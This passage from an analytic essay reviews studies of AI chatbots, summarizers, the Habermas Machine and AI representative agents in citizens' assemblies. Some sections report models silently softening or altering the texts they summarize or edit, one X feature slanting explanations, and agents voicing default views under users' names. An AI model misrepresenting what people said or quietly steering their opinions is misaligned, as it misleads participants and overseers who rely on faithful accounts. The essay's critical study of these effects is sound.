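None of those participants had to discuss the issue with other people afterwards. Three recent projects put AI into settings where they did.

The Wuppertal researchers built a chatbot for an assembly on how to encourage democratic participation in a mid-sized German town. Blank (2026), in *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly*, describes the assembly as the first German mini-public to offer members an AI system designed for the purpose. The team loaded the chatbot only with information from the assembly's experts, and members could question it at any time. Blank's team observed the meetings, surveyed members before, during and after the assembly, and interviewed some of them. Her published abstract gives no figures on whether opinions moved and mentions no comparable assembly without the chatbot. Without that comparison, it would be hard to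 separate the chatbot's effect from that of the speakers and the discussion.

*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) reports a trial with a comparison group. The trial consisted of two three-hour sessions in Ravensthorpe, in the Kirklees district of northern England. Fourteen residents took part without AI, and 15 had a chatbot that drew on scientific, national, regional and council documents. Members asked their questions aloud, and a facilitator at each table typed them in and read out the answers.

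Two council climate officers and a university researcher then scored the proposals without knowing which session had produced them. The proposals from the AI session scored about 37% higher on average, but that session produced only 18, compared with 24 in the other, because consulting the tool slowed the discussion. Some of the gain might have come from the chatbot steering people toward ideas the council already liked, since its collection included the council's own policies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the university researcher gave the AI session a bigger advantage (45%) than the two officers did (31% and 34%).

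Despite its 42 proposals, the trial was small, with only one session of each kind. The AI session came second, after the charity that facilitated both had already practiced once. All three men were in the session without AI. Differences between the sessions other than the use of AI could therefore have produced some of the gap in scores.

Members of both groups became more concerned about climate change, and the AI made no significant difference. With 29 people, the study could have detected only a large difference. Self-rated knowledge rose on average in both groups, but it fell for some people who had used the AI, and the AI group's ratings became more alike. Spaiser and colleagues worry that the tool may lead people to trust their own experience less.

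A published excerpt from one table shows how a chatbot can shape what members discuss without arguing for anything. A member asked how climate change affects Ravensthorpe. The chatbot replied that it had no specific information about the place and listed risks for the wider area, including flooding, drought, wildfires and changes to growing seasons. It first called Ravensthorpe a suburb and later a rural area. The members then began writing down concerns, and flooding, vegetation and crops soon came up. One member raised pest control and rats, which weren't in the answer. This is only one excerpt, and the members might have thought of flooding anyway, but no one at the table questioned whether a list for a rural area fitted their neighborhood.

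The third project is the largest and tested AI as an interviewer. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an October 2026 study from Google DeepMind, recruited 1,173 Americans and put them in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. For the next seven minutes, the researchers gave each group one of three tasks:

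- Some people talked to an AI "reflector." It asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent would reason.
- Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own.
- The rest watched an unrelated video.

Each group then discussed the policy by text chat. Discussions after the reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those after the video on an index that covers, for example, how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. About 62% of the reflector groups scored higher than the median video group. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same language model ran the reflector and scored the discussions, so its scores may be biased toward a style it had encouraged. The researchers considered the scores reliable after comparing them with those of another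 Google model and with human judgments of 108 messages.

Opinions moved by nearly the same amount in all three conditions, with an average change from start to finish of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the reflector, 0.76 with solitary writing and 0.79 with the video. The direction of change did not differ either. Li and colleagues conclude that the reflector does not systematically steer people.

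However, people who used the reflector changed their answers earlier. Before the discussion began, 30% of them had done so, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. Some of the change that other groups went through together therefore happened in a private conversation with the reflector. That seems harmless if the reflector stays neutral, but slanted questions would influence members when nobody else could object.

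### Which safeguards researchers have tested

The most common safeguard is a fixed set of vetted sources. The chatbots in Wuppertal and Kirklees used one. So does a tool that lets the public ask questions about a French citizens' convention, which draws on the convention's debates and report, according to Democracy Technologies. Limiting the sources should reduce invented facts, and it lets a board of people with different views check the collection in advance. But nobody in these projects compared a restricted chatbot with an unrestricted one, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Limiting the sources also doesn't control how a chatbot orders information, what it emphasizes or whether it tends to agree with the asker. The muddled description of Ravensthorpe came from a chatbot with a carefully selected collection, which experts had tested beforehand.

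The reflector is stricter and supplies no facts. It was instructed to suggest that people who asked for information look it up themselves. This removes the problem of choosing sources, but only a tool that interviews members can work this way, since a briefing tool has to provide information.

A second safeguard is to make every answer visible to all members. The Kirklees trial did this at each table, though not across the whole room. Other members could hear the question and challenge the answer, and the facilitator could have corrected it. We don't know whether this reduced the chatbot's influence, because no group used it privately for comparison. Sharing answers also takes up discussion time and brings back the problem Blank wanted to solve, that some people are too shy to ask in public. An assembly could avoid this by letting members submit questions anonymously and posting every question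 and answer on a shared page. Facilitators could then correct mistakes on the page before the discussion.

The third safeguard is for members to form their own view before they consult the AI. Li and colleagues tested something similar in the group that wrote alone, whose discussions were no better than those of the group that watched the video. Writing alone also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video did, perhaps because people who reason by themselves mostly collect arguments for what they already think. It did lower people's ratings of how well they understood the policy, which may be a good sign, since people often overestimate their understanding.

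That experiment tested whether writing first improves discussion, not whether it protects people from a slanted tool. Other studies suggest that any protection is incomplete. Participants in the shopping experiment rated each product before they saw the AI summary, and those in the persuasion experiments stated their opinion before the conversation, yet the AI still influenced both groups. But choosing a number on a scale takes less thought than writing out reasons, and none of these studies included people who did not give a view first, so writing first might still reduce the effect. Researchers should test this with a deliberately slanted briefing.

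Two simpler measures have better experimental support, though the experiments were done outside assemblies. Showing the original material before the summary reduced the summary's influence in the shopping experiment. Limiting the length and speed of replies reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 debating experiments, but people who talked to the limited AI also rated their learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.

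## AI summaries of what members said

AI summarizers condense what members say, whereas briefing tools influence what members know before they talk. Large forums need some kind of summary because each participant sees only the part of the discussion they took part in, as *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out. Members need the summary to build on what happened at the other tables, and the next round of discussion starts from it.

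An expert can correct a mistake in a briefing, but only the people at the table, or someone who reads the whole transcript, would notice a mistake in a summary of what members said.

### From recording to summary

Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city, began a citizens' assembly of 40 randomly selected residents in March 2026. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes how a phone in the middle of each table recorded the small-group discussions. Dembrane's software transcribed and analyzed each conversation. Members and facilitators then checked the analysis together and could edit any misrepresentations. The results, translated where necessary, went to the full assembly at the end of each session.

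Other summarizers work in much the same way, and each step can lose or change something:

- **Recording.** A microphone misses facial expressions and people who say nothing. Esch members could also pause the recording when they wanted to keep a remark private, which kept the remark out of the summary too.
- **Transcription.** Software can mishear accents, local names and people who talk over one another. In Esch it did not identify speakers. That protects privacy, but the transcript alone can't show whether three people raised an objection or one person raised it three times.
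- **Clustering.** A model groups similar remarks into themes. A member who worries about disabled parking may end up under "parking," together with people who just want more spaces.
- **Condensation.** A model writes a few sentences about each theme. It has to choose what to leave out, what to put first and how strongly to word it. "I'd support this if the ramp stays" can easily become support.
- **Display.** Members or officials read the result, often without the transcript beside it.

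Models seem to sort material into fewer, broader themes than people do. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found that a model's themes were fewer and much larger than those a human analyst drew from the same material. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers found nine themes, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o found six each. A third of the human themes appeared in neither AI version. The human themes gave more weight to emotional distress and personal circumstances, while the AI themes gave more to systems and procedures. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the human list is not the only correct one, but an assembly would want to know if a summary had left out its members' distress.

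Condensing an argument is harder than condensing a list of opinions, because the summary has to keep each reason attached to the right conclusion. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) cites human evaluations that found AI summaries of argumentative texts fell short when the task required logical understanding. One alternative is to keep the argument's structure. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes the BCause platform, where software sorts remarks from a transcript into issues, positions and arguments. A human curator reviews the result and edits it if necessary before the discussion continues online.

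### Six objectors at four tables

Suppose 40 members, seated at four tables of ten, discuss closing a street to cars. Six of them object that the plan removes disabled parking. Two sit at the first table, two at the second, and one each at the third and fourth. Each table's summary includes only the points that at least three people at that table made. The objection then appears in none of the four summaries, although 15% of the assembly holds it.

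Now suppose three members at one table want an exemption for motorcycles. Their view stays in the summary with half as much support. If organizers then report that it came up at one table in four, readers may think a quarter of the assembly supports it, when only 7.5% does.

With random seating, the objection disappears 41% of the time, even if everyone who holds it speaks up. The six objectors can occupy 40 seats in 3,838,380 ways, and 1,579,500 of those put no more than two of them at any table.

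| Members who hold the view | Share of the assembly | Chance that all four summaries omit it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 64% |
| 6 | 15% | 41% |
| 7 | 17.5% | 20% |
| 8 | 20% | 5% |
| 9 or more | 22.5% or more | 0% |

When nine people sit at four tables, at least three must share one, so the rule never disadvantages a large group. The four summaries together could misrepresent the assembly even if each one fairly described its own table.

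Seating also affects which concerns end up in a summary. After the first session, Esch's facilitators grouped members by language because constant interpretation slowed the discussion. A concern common among speakers of one language would then be concentrated at one table and would probably stay in the summary, while one scattered across languages might be left out.

The organizers could avoid the problem by combining every table's full list of points before dropping any. The objection would then have six supporters and the motorcycle exemption three. But a transcript without speaker names doesn't show how many people support each point, so somebody would have to ask for a show of hands. Real summarizers are also harder to correct than the one in the example, because a language model has no stated rule of three that organizers could find and change.

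### How well summaries represent people

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this with a dataset called DeliberationBank. Americans wrote 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, on subjects from tipping to refugee policy. Five AI models wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions.

Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The models had summarized other people's opinions, so the ratings measure whether members of the public could find a view like theirs in the text.

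The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would score a given summary. They used it to grade 18 AI summarizers on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini came first with 0.622, closely followed by GPT-5 and two Claude models, and the smallest model was last with 0.550. These scores correspond to a range of about 3.4 to 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off.

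To find out what happened to minority positions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways:

- They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. With every model, those who said yes were less well represented than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.
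- They used software to pick out the tenth or so of opinions whose content was most unusual, such as the view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

The two methods identified groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%. The researchers then applied the second method to all ten original questions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 when they chose opinions at random. It was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so choosing a better model wouldn't solve the problem.

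A gap of 0.036 is modest, about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but an average can hide opinions that a summary leaves out entirely. The scores are also the trained judge's predictions rather than direct human ratings. Those predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model but too low to trust for any single opinion. The judge may have seen few unusual opinions in training and could be underrating how well the summaries cover them.

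A summary should also give less space to a rare opinion than to a common one. Summaries do harm when they leave a position out entirely, or when they repeatedly shorten or drop what the same kinds of people said. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) argues that standard metrics of summary quality don't adequately capture this second problem. It says summaries of parliamentary debates should not systematically favor speakers because of when they speak, their party or their language. Enríquez and colleagues add that minority viewpoints are often scarce both in models' training text and in the summaries they write.

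### Changes of framing

A summary can include every point and still change the tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labeled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases on average, with rates between 21.9% and 26.2% for the interviews and between 14.5% and 34.5% for the reviews.

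Nearly all of these changes were into or out of neutral. In the interviews, fewer than 1% of summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse. The most common change was from negative to neutral (8.9% to 13.1%), followed by neutral to negative (7.3% to 8.6%). Some of this is presumably noise, since a text near the border between two labels could get either one. In an assembly, though, a shift from negative to neutral could mean that officials read that members had "questions" when they had been angry.

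The models in this experiment were old or small (the best known was GPT-3.5-turbo), so the 21.86% is a poor guide to current models. Some problems seem to have shrunk. Alessa and colleagues found that about 6% of summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of the text. The DeliberationBank researchers looked for a similar effect in GPT-5-mini and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found no consistent pattern. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which studied political bias in summaries of several news articles, also found that the order of the articles made no difference.

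Larger models aren't always more faithful summarizers, however. In the same 2026 tests, the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models scored slightly lower on factual consistency than two smaller ones. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, in which developers adjust a model toward preferred answers, causes models to depart silently from the texts they summarize. The researchers asked models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to summarize a document in one sentence, and a second model checked the result against a claim in the document. If their explanation is right, a summary could soften or omit a member's claim because the claim conflicts with what the model learned in training, and readers would have no sign of the change.

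### Drift toward neutral conclusions

Models can also change what a text concludes. In a study by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without AI. Among people who had the model write much of their text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

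People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without AI. But participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the results as people who wrote without AI.

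A second experiment removed that choice. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise them. The models changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. In one of these corrections, a student's conclusion that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars became one of looking forward to their advantages. All three models moved the essays toward support for the technology, so models don't always pull a text toward the middle. Students who revised their own work made smaller changes, in many directions.

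The models also made the essays less personal, cutting pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions and by 31% to 56% when told to make minimal edits. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The students relied more on personal experience, while the models' versions relied more on statistics and logic. In an assembly, a summary might turn "I can't get my wheelchair out of the car on that slope" into "concerns about accessibility," which is accurate but much easier for other members to vote against.

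Summarizing a discussion differs from editing an essay, but it gives a model more freedom to reword than a grammar check does. Most organizers want a summary with a neutral tone, but that tone is misleading when members were not evenly divided. If 30 of 40 members opposed a plan, "members expressed a range of views" is true but omits the main result.

### Comparisons with human analysts

An AI summary only needs to be as good as the human notes it would replace. There seems to be no published experiment comparing AI and human summaries of the same citizens' assembly. The nearest evidence comes from British government consultations, in which the public sends in written comments and analysts sort them into themes.

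The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind comparison, in which neither the AI nor the human analysts saw the other's work. The tool found about 75% of the themes the humans found. When it sorted comments into themes that people had written, it scored 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes. In live use, where officials reviewed and corrected the tool's output, it had found 90% of the final themes and scored 0.93. Some of that improvement is probably because the officials started from the tool's answers, and people tend to stay close to the answer they start from.

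Errors also accumulate from step to step. The department cites an experiment in which models had to find the themes and then assign comments to them, with a best F1 score of only 0.45. A model can't assign a comment to a theme it missed in the first step. The department's tool therefore lists rare themes separately as "golden insights," and officials check a sample of comments for anything missing.

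*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for the British government, covers a consultation on disability benefits. In one phase, a reviewer checked the themes an AI tool had assigned to each of 70,738 comments. The tool's F1 score against the reviewers was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers judging the same comments. The reviewers saw the tool's choices before making their own, which may have raised its score.

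Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so the tool missed points about three times as often as it invented them. The Incubator for AI concluded that these errors hardly changed which themes ranked highest, but its test left out any theme that fewer than 5% of comments mentioned. The result is therefore reassuring about the main themes but provides no evidence about the rarest ones.

Human analysts also disagree with one another. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared how GPT-5 and human analysts grouped the same survey answers, using an index on which 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement among the human analysts was 0.68, and agreement between them and GPT-5 was 0.54 on themes. Agreement between GPT-5's own repeated attempts was higher, at 0.76. This consistency is useful for checking the work, but a model can also make the same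 omission every time.

Readers' preferences are a poor way to choose between human and AI summaries. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that AI had edited, while about 27% each preferred human-written and fully AI-generated ones. Members may likewise prefer a polished summary for its clarity, whether or not it is accurate.

### A layer between people and their words

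Many people who run assemblies object even to accurate AI summaries. Chwalisz and colleagues report a facilitator's view that sorting ideas into themes "is the heart of the process," and that handing it to somebody else would make the result worse. Others described an "instant lacklustreness" when AI takes over this work and energy leaves the room. Zakia Elvang of We Do Democracy warned of a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and the encounter they have just had. The wrap looks transparent, but it distances people from conclusions that are supposed to be theirs.

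This objection applies even if models make no mistakes. When members argue about whether disabled parking belongs under "parking" or "access," they find out what the objectors mean and decide together how much it matters. A finished list of themes lets them skip this discussion. The evidence for the objection is mostly practitioners' experience, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether members who sort their own ideas reach different recommendations than members who are given a list.

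One argument for AI summaries is that synthesis by hand takes many hours and can itself lose nuance and minority views, as Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge. The Department for Transport estimates that its AI tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. It also notes that analysts sometimes read only a sample of the comments in large consultations, whereas the tool processes all of them.

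Human note-takers miss things as well. In Esch, facilitators no longer had to pause the conversation to write down every word, and a facilitator who spoke no French could follow what the French-speaking tables had discussed. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025) used transcripts to reconstruct how each delegate's perspective changed during an assembly, something the usual final report doesn't show. Democracy Technologies describes the French convention's AI tool as a way for the public to follow debates that are open but too long to read.

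Some of this praise comes from interested parties. DemocracyNext helped design the Esch assembly, and a co-founder of Dembrane co-wrote *Deliberative Muscles & AI* with Chwalisz. Neither publication compares a group that used the software with one that didn't.

Chwalisz and colleagues propose treating the AI's text as a first draft that members question and revise. In the four-table example, members at each table would see that disabled parking was missing, and a single objector could ask to put it back. This check has to happen at the table, because members elsewhere don't know what is missing. It also depends on people being willing to hold up the group at the end of a long day.

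A diagram may preserve more of what members said than a written summary. Dembrane is testing one that links each argument to the ones most similar to it, so that unusual arguments sit at the edges, where members can still find them. Members could also write the first list of themes and use AI only to search the transcript for points they missed.

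## AI drafts of the group's statement

Members can check a summary against the transcript, but a group statement has no original to compare it with. Whoever writes the first draft supplies much of the wording, and the members mostly react to it. The best-tested AI drafter is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

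### How the system writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system made of two language models. The researchers trained one to write statements and the other to predict how much a given person would agree with them. A group of about five people takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and goes through these steps:

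1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The first model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
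6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The system then writes and selects new statements using the critiques, and the members vote again.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. Members never talk to each other or read each other's opinions. Mediators call this a caucus, because the mediator deals with each person separately before proposing something to everyone.

In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated vote in steps 3 and 4 raised members' endorsement more than any other part of the system. Because of this vote, the group sees only drafts that a model predicts its members will like.

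### A vote among three drafts

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose three members are discussing whether to close a street to cars. Statement A would close it, statement B would close it only on weekends, and statement C would leave it open.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
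| Chloe | B | A | C |

Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. In pairs, Ben and Chloe prefer B to A, and Ana and Chloe prefer B to C. B beats both alternatives by two votes to one, so it wins.

Larger groups can produce a cycle. Suppose nine members prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method scores a chain of victories by the smallest winning vote in it. The chain from A to C through B scores 6, while C's direct victory over A scores only 5, so A wins. The researchers chose this method partly because near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

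The method ignores how strongly people feel. If Chloe came to like A slightly more than B, A would beat both alternatives by two to one and win, even though it is Ben's last choice. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a majority rule like this is unsuited to finding common ground. In their example, a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method selects it.

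Chooi and colleagues propose a standard called the proportional veto core, which gives every coalition blocking power in proportion to its size. Ben is a third of his group, so he could block any statement he ranked below more than two-thirds of the candidates. With three candidates he could block nothing, because even his least favorite would rank below only two of the three, which is exactly two-thirds. With 16 he could block his five least favorite. In tests on simulated preferences, the researchers found that the Schulze method could pick statements that fell well short of this standard.

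### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with 5,734 UK adults. To compare the AI with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

The AI's statements were longer than the human mediators', at about 126 words compared with 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people who had not taken part found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The mediators were amateurs and had no critique round, so the experiment did not compare the system with a professional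 who can revise.

Critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. Since people may favor a text they have put more work into, the researchers had 245 other people write critiques and then rank new statements, only some of which incorporated the critiques. The groups ranked those statements higher.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points, and an even split scores zero. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth discussion.

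For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, found 200 people representative of the UK population. They met online for three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony a real assembly would hear. Participants again became less divided. Opinions also shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

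### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues also measured whose views the statements reflected. They used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes" on the question. They then calculated how much weight on the minority's opinions would account for each statement's place on the line.

Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. On a line with the minority's opinions at 0 and the majority's at 100, the revision would move the statement from 71 to 64.

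This is probably because the first statement leans toward the majority, so most of the objections come from the minority. Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on what the statement is for. It may be justified if it helps produce a text that everyone can accept, but it also rewards people who exaggerate their objections. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes members are sincere and recommend research on how strategic members could manipulate it.

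These weights are averages, so they don't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group. They also measure only how far a text leans toward yes or no. A statement could lean the right amount and still leave out why the minority objects, as a summary can.

The group statements gave the minority more than its share, but members' own opinions were more likely to move toward the majority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

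### Persuaded by one another or by the wording

Members learn each other's reasons only in the AI's words, so the experiments can't easily separate the group's influence from the drafter's. Some evidence points to the group. The more a member endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected where the others had started. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

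Other evidence points to the drafting as the cause. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their division did not change. However, these people were recruited separately and wrote no critiques, so the missing statement wasn't the only difference. Reading a statement presented as the group's view may also change people's opinions simply because they learn what the group thinks.

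The researchers checked whether slanted drafts explained the shifts in the representative sample. For each group, they compared the share of statements that leaned toward "yes" with the share of members who moved that way. The estimated relationship was 0.11 and not statistically significant, but the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about -0.04 to 0.26, which includes a moderate effect. Because the test compares groups, it would also miss a slant that affected every group equally.

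A uniform slant is a realistic concern. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) audited a feature on the social network X that uses Grok to explain posts. The feature favored the pro-life side on posts about abortion, and the researchers traced this to one component of X's instructions to the model.

Because members of a caucus don't talk to one another, an experiment could show people in the same group different drafts. Three comparisons would help:

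- Some members read a statement by one drafter and others read a statement by another, both written from the same opinions. If their positions end up in different places, the wording moved them.
- Some members read a statement that the model wrote from the question alone, without anybody's opinions. If they move as far as the others, their fellow members' reasons weren't needed.
- The model rewrites the statement with one member's opinion removed. If a sentence survives many such reruns, it probably owed little to that member.

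*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes tracing each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. Members could then see which parts came from them and challenge any that misrepresent them. Zaghouani has published a design and a plan for evaluating it, but no results.

### Endorsing a text without reasoning toward it

Several critics accept that people like the statements but doubt that liking them amounts to deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system gives people a secondary role. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation instead of replacing it.

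Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes the objection testable. Members may rate a draft highly because they have worked through their differences, or because the model has found wording that nobody minds. He suggests telling these apart with the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after deliberating, members rate a list of considerations about the issue and rank the policy options. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. A pair scores well when the two similarities match.

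Suppose two members' ratings have a correlation of 0.6 and their rankings 0.5. The index for this pair is 1 minus twice the gap between the correlations, or 0.8. They disagree somewhat about what to do, roughly as much as their reasons would lead us to expect. If the correlation is instead 0.1 for ratings and 0.9 for rankings, the index is -0.6. These two members want the same policy for unrelated reasons, as we might find if both had signed an agreeable text without discussing it.

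The Habermas Machine may win people over with vague language. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this on the system's statements in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. One member of the team, Michiel Bakker, helped build the system. The team had AI models play people with different interests and judge whether each statement permitted or prohibited various concrete cases. A statement scores 0 if the simulated readers all agree, 1 if they split evenly, and 0.64 if 80% of them read it the same way.

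As statements became more ambiguous, fewer members strongly agreed and more agreed slightly or were neutral, while disagreement barely changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have reduced enthusiasm without reducing opposition. But simulated readers are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human readers' scores in a test on university speech policies, and nobody has compared the two on the Habermas Machine's topics.

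The best reply to the critics is that human drafters raise the same problem. Assemblies often leave the wording of their reports to facilitators or a small committee, and most members approve a text they did not write. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even if they still disagree with parts of it. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually said they felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure. These answers are weak evidence, because people often don't notice how a text has influenced them.

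The reply shows that AI drafters aren't the only ones open to suspicion, but they still differ from human drafters. Members can ask a human drafter why she chose a word, and she has usually heard the argument that led to it. The Habermas Machine generates many drafts and keeps the ones it predicts will win the most approval, which is more systematic than the selection any committee does. One model could also write for hundreds of assemblies and introduce the same slant into all of them. On the other hand, organizers can run the software again with one opinion removed, which they can't do with a committee.

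Tessler and colleagues list jury deliberation among the situations where people need to agree on a text. The objection is much stronger for juries, because jurors are supposed to argue with one another over the evidence, and a caucus would let them reach a verdict without hearing one another.

### From five people to a thousand

Tessler and colleagues' 2026 assessment is mostly about scale. It starts from a dilemma described by political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A human mediator can't combine a thousand written opinions, but a language model can read them all at once.

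They warn that seeking approval from so many people could produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions. They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Members could inspect the text at every level, but each level adds another chance of losing a view that is spread thinly across the tables.

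Fairness also depends on the model that predicts members' rankings. If it predicts some people's rankings less accurately, perhaps because they write in nonstandard English, their preferences have less influence on the result. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct these predictions. They also concede that private mediation may not build the trust and empathy that people develop face to face, and they don't know whether members would act in good faith when making real political decisions. There is still little evidence from outside the original experiments, and an independent study of a real assembly would add more than another study of online volunteers.

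### Sending an AI to deliberate

The Habermas Machine still requires people to write, read and vote. Some researchers want to remove that requirement with AI representatives, which deliberate on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does this. A user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions by itself, where it writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes proposes one. The Schulze method combines the rankings to pick a winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions, usually one that looks likely to misrepresent them.

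By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the agents' 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive.

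Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The most likely explanation is that the models filled in their own default views where they knew too little about the user. This is troubling because those views would enter the deliberation under the user's name, and the user could correct them only after noticing them.

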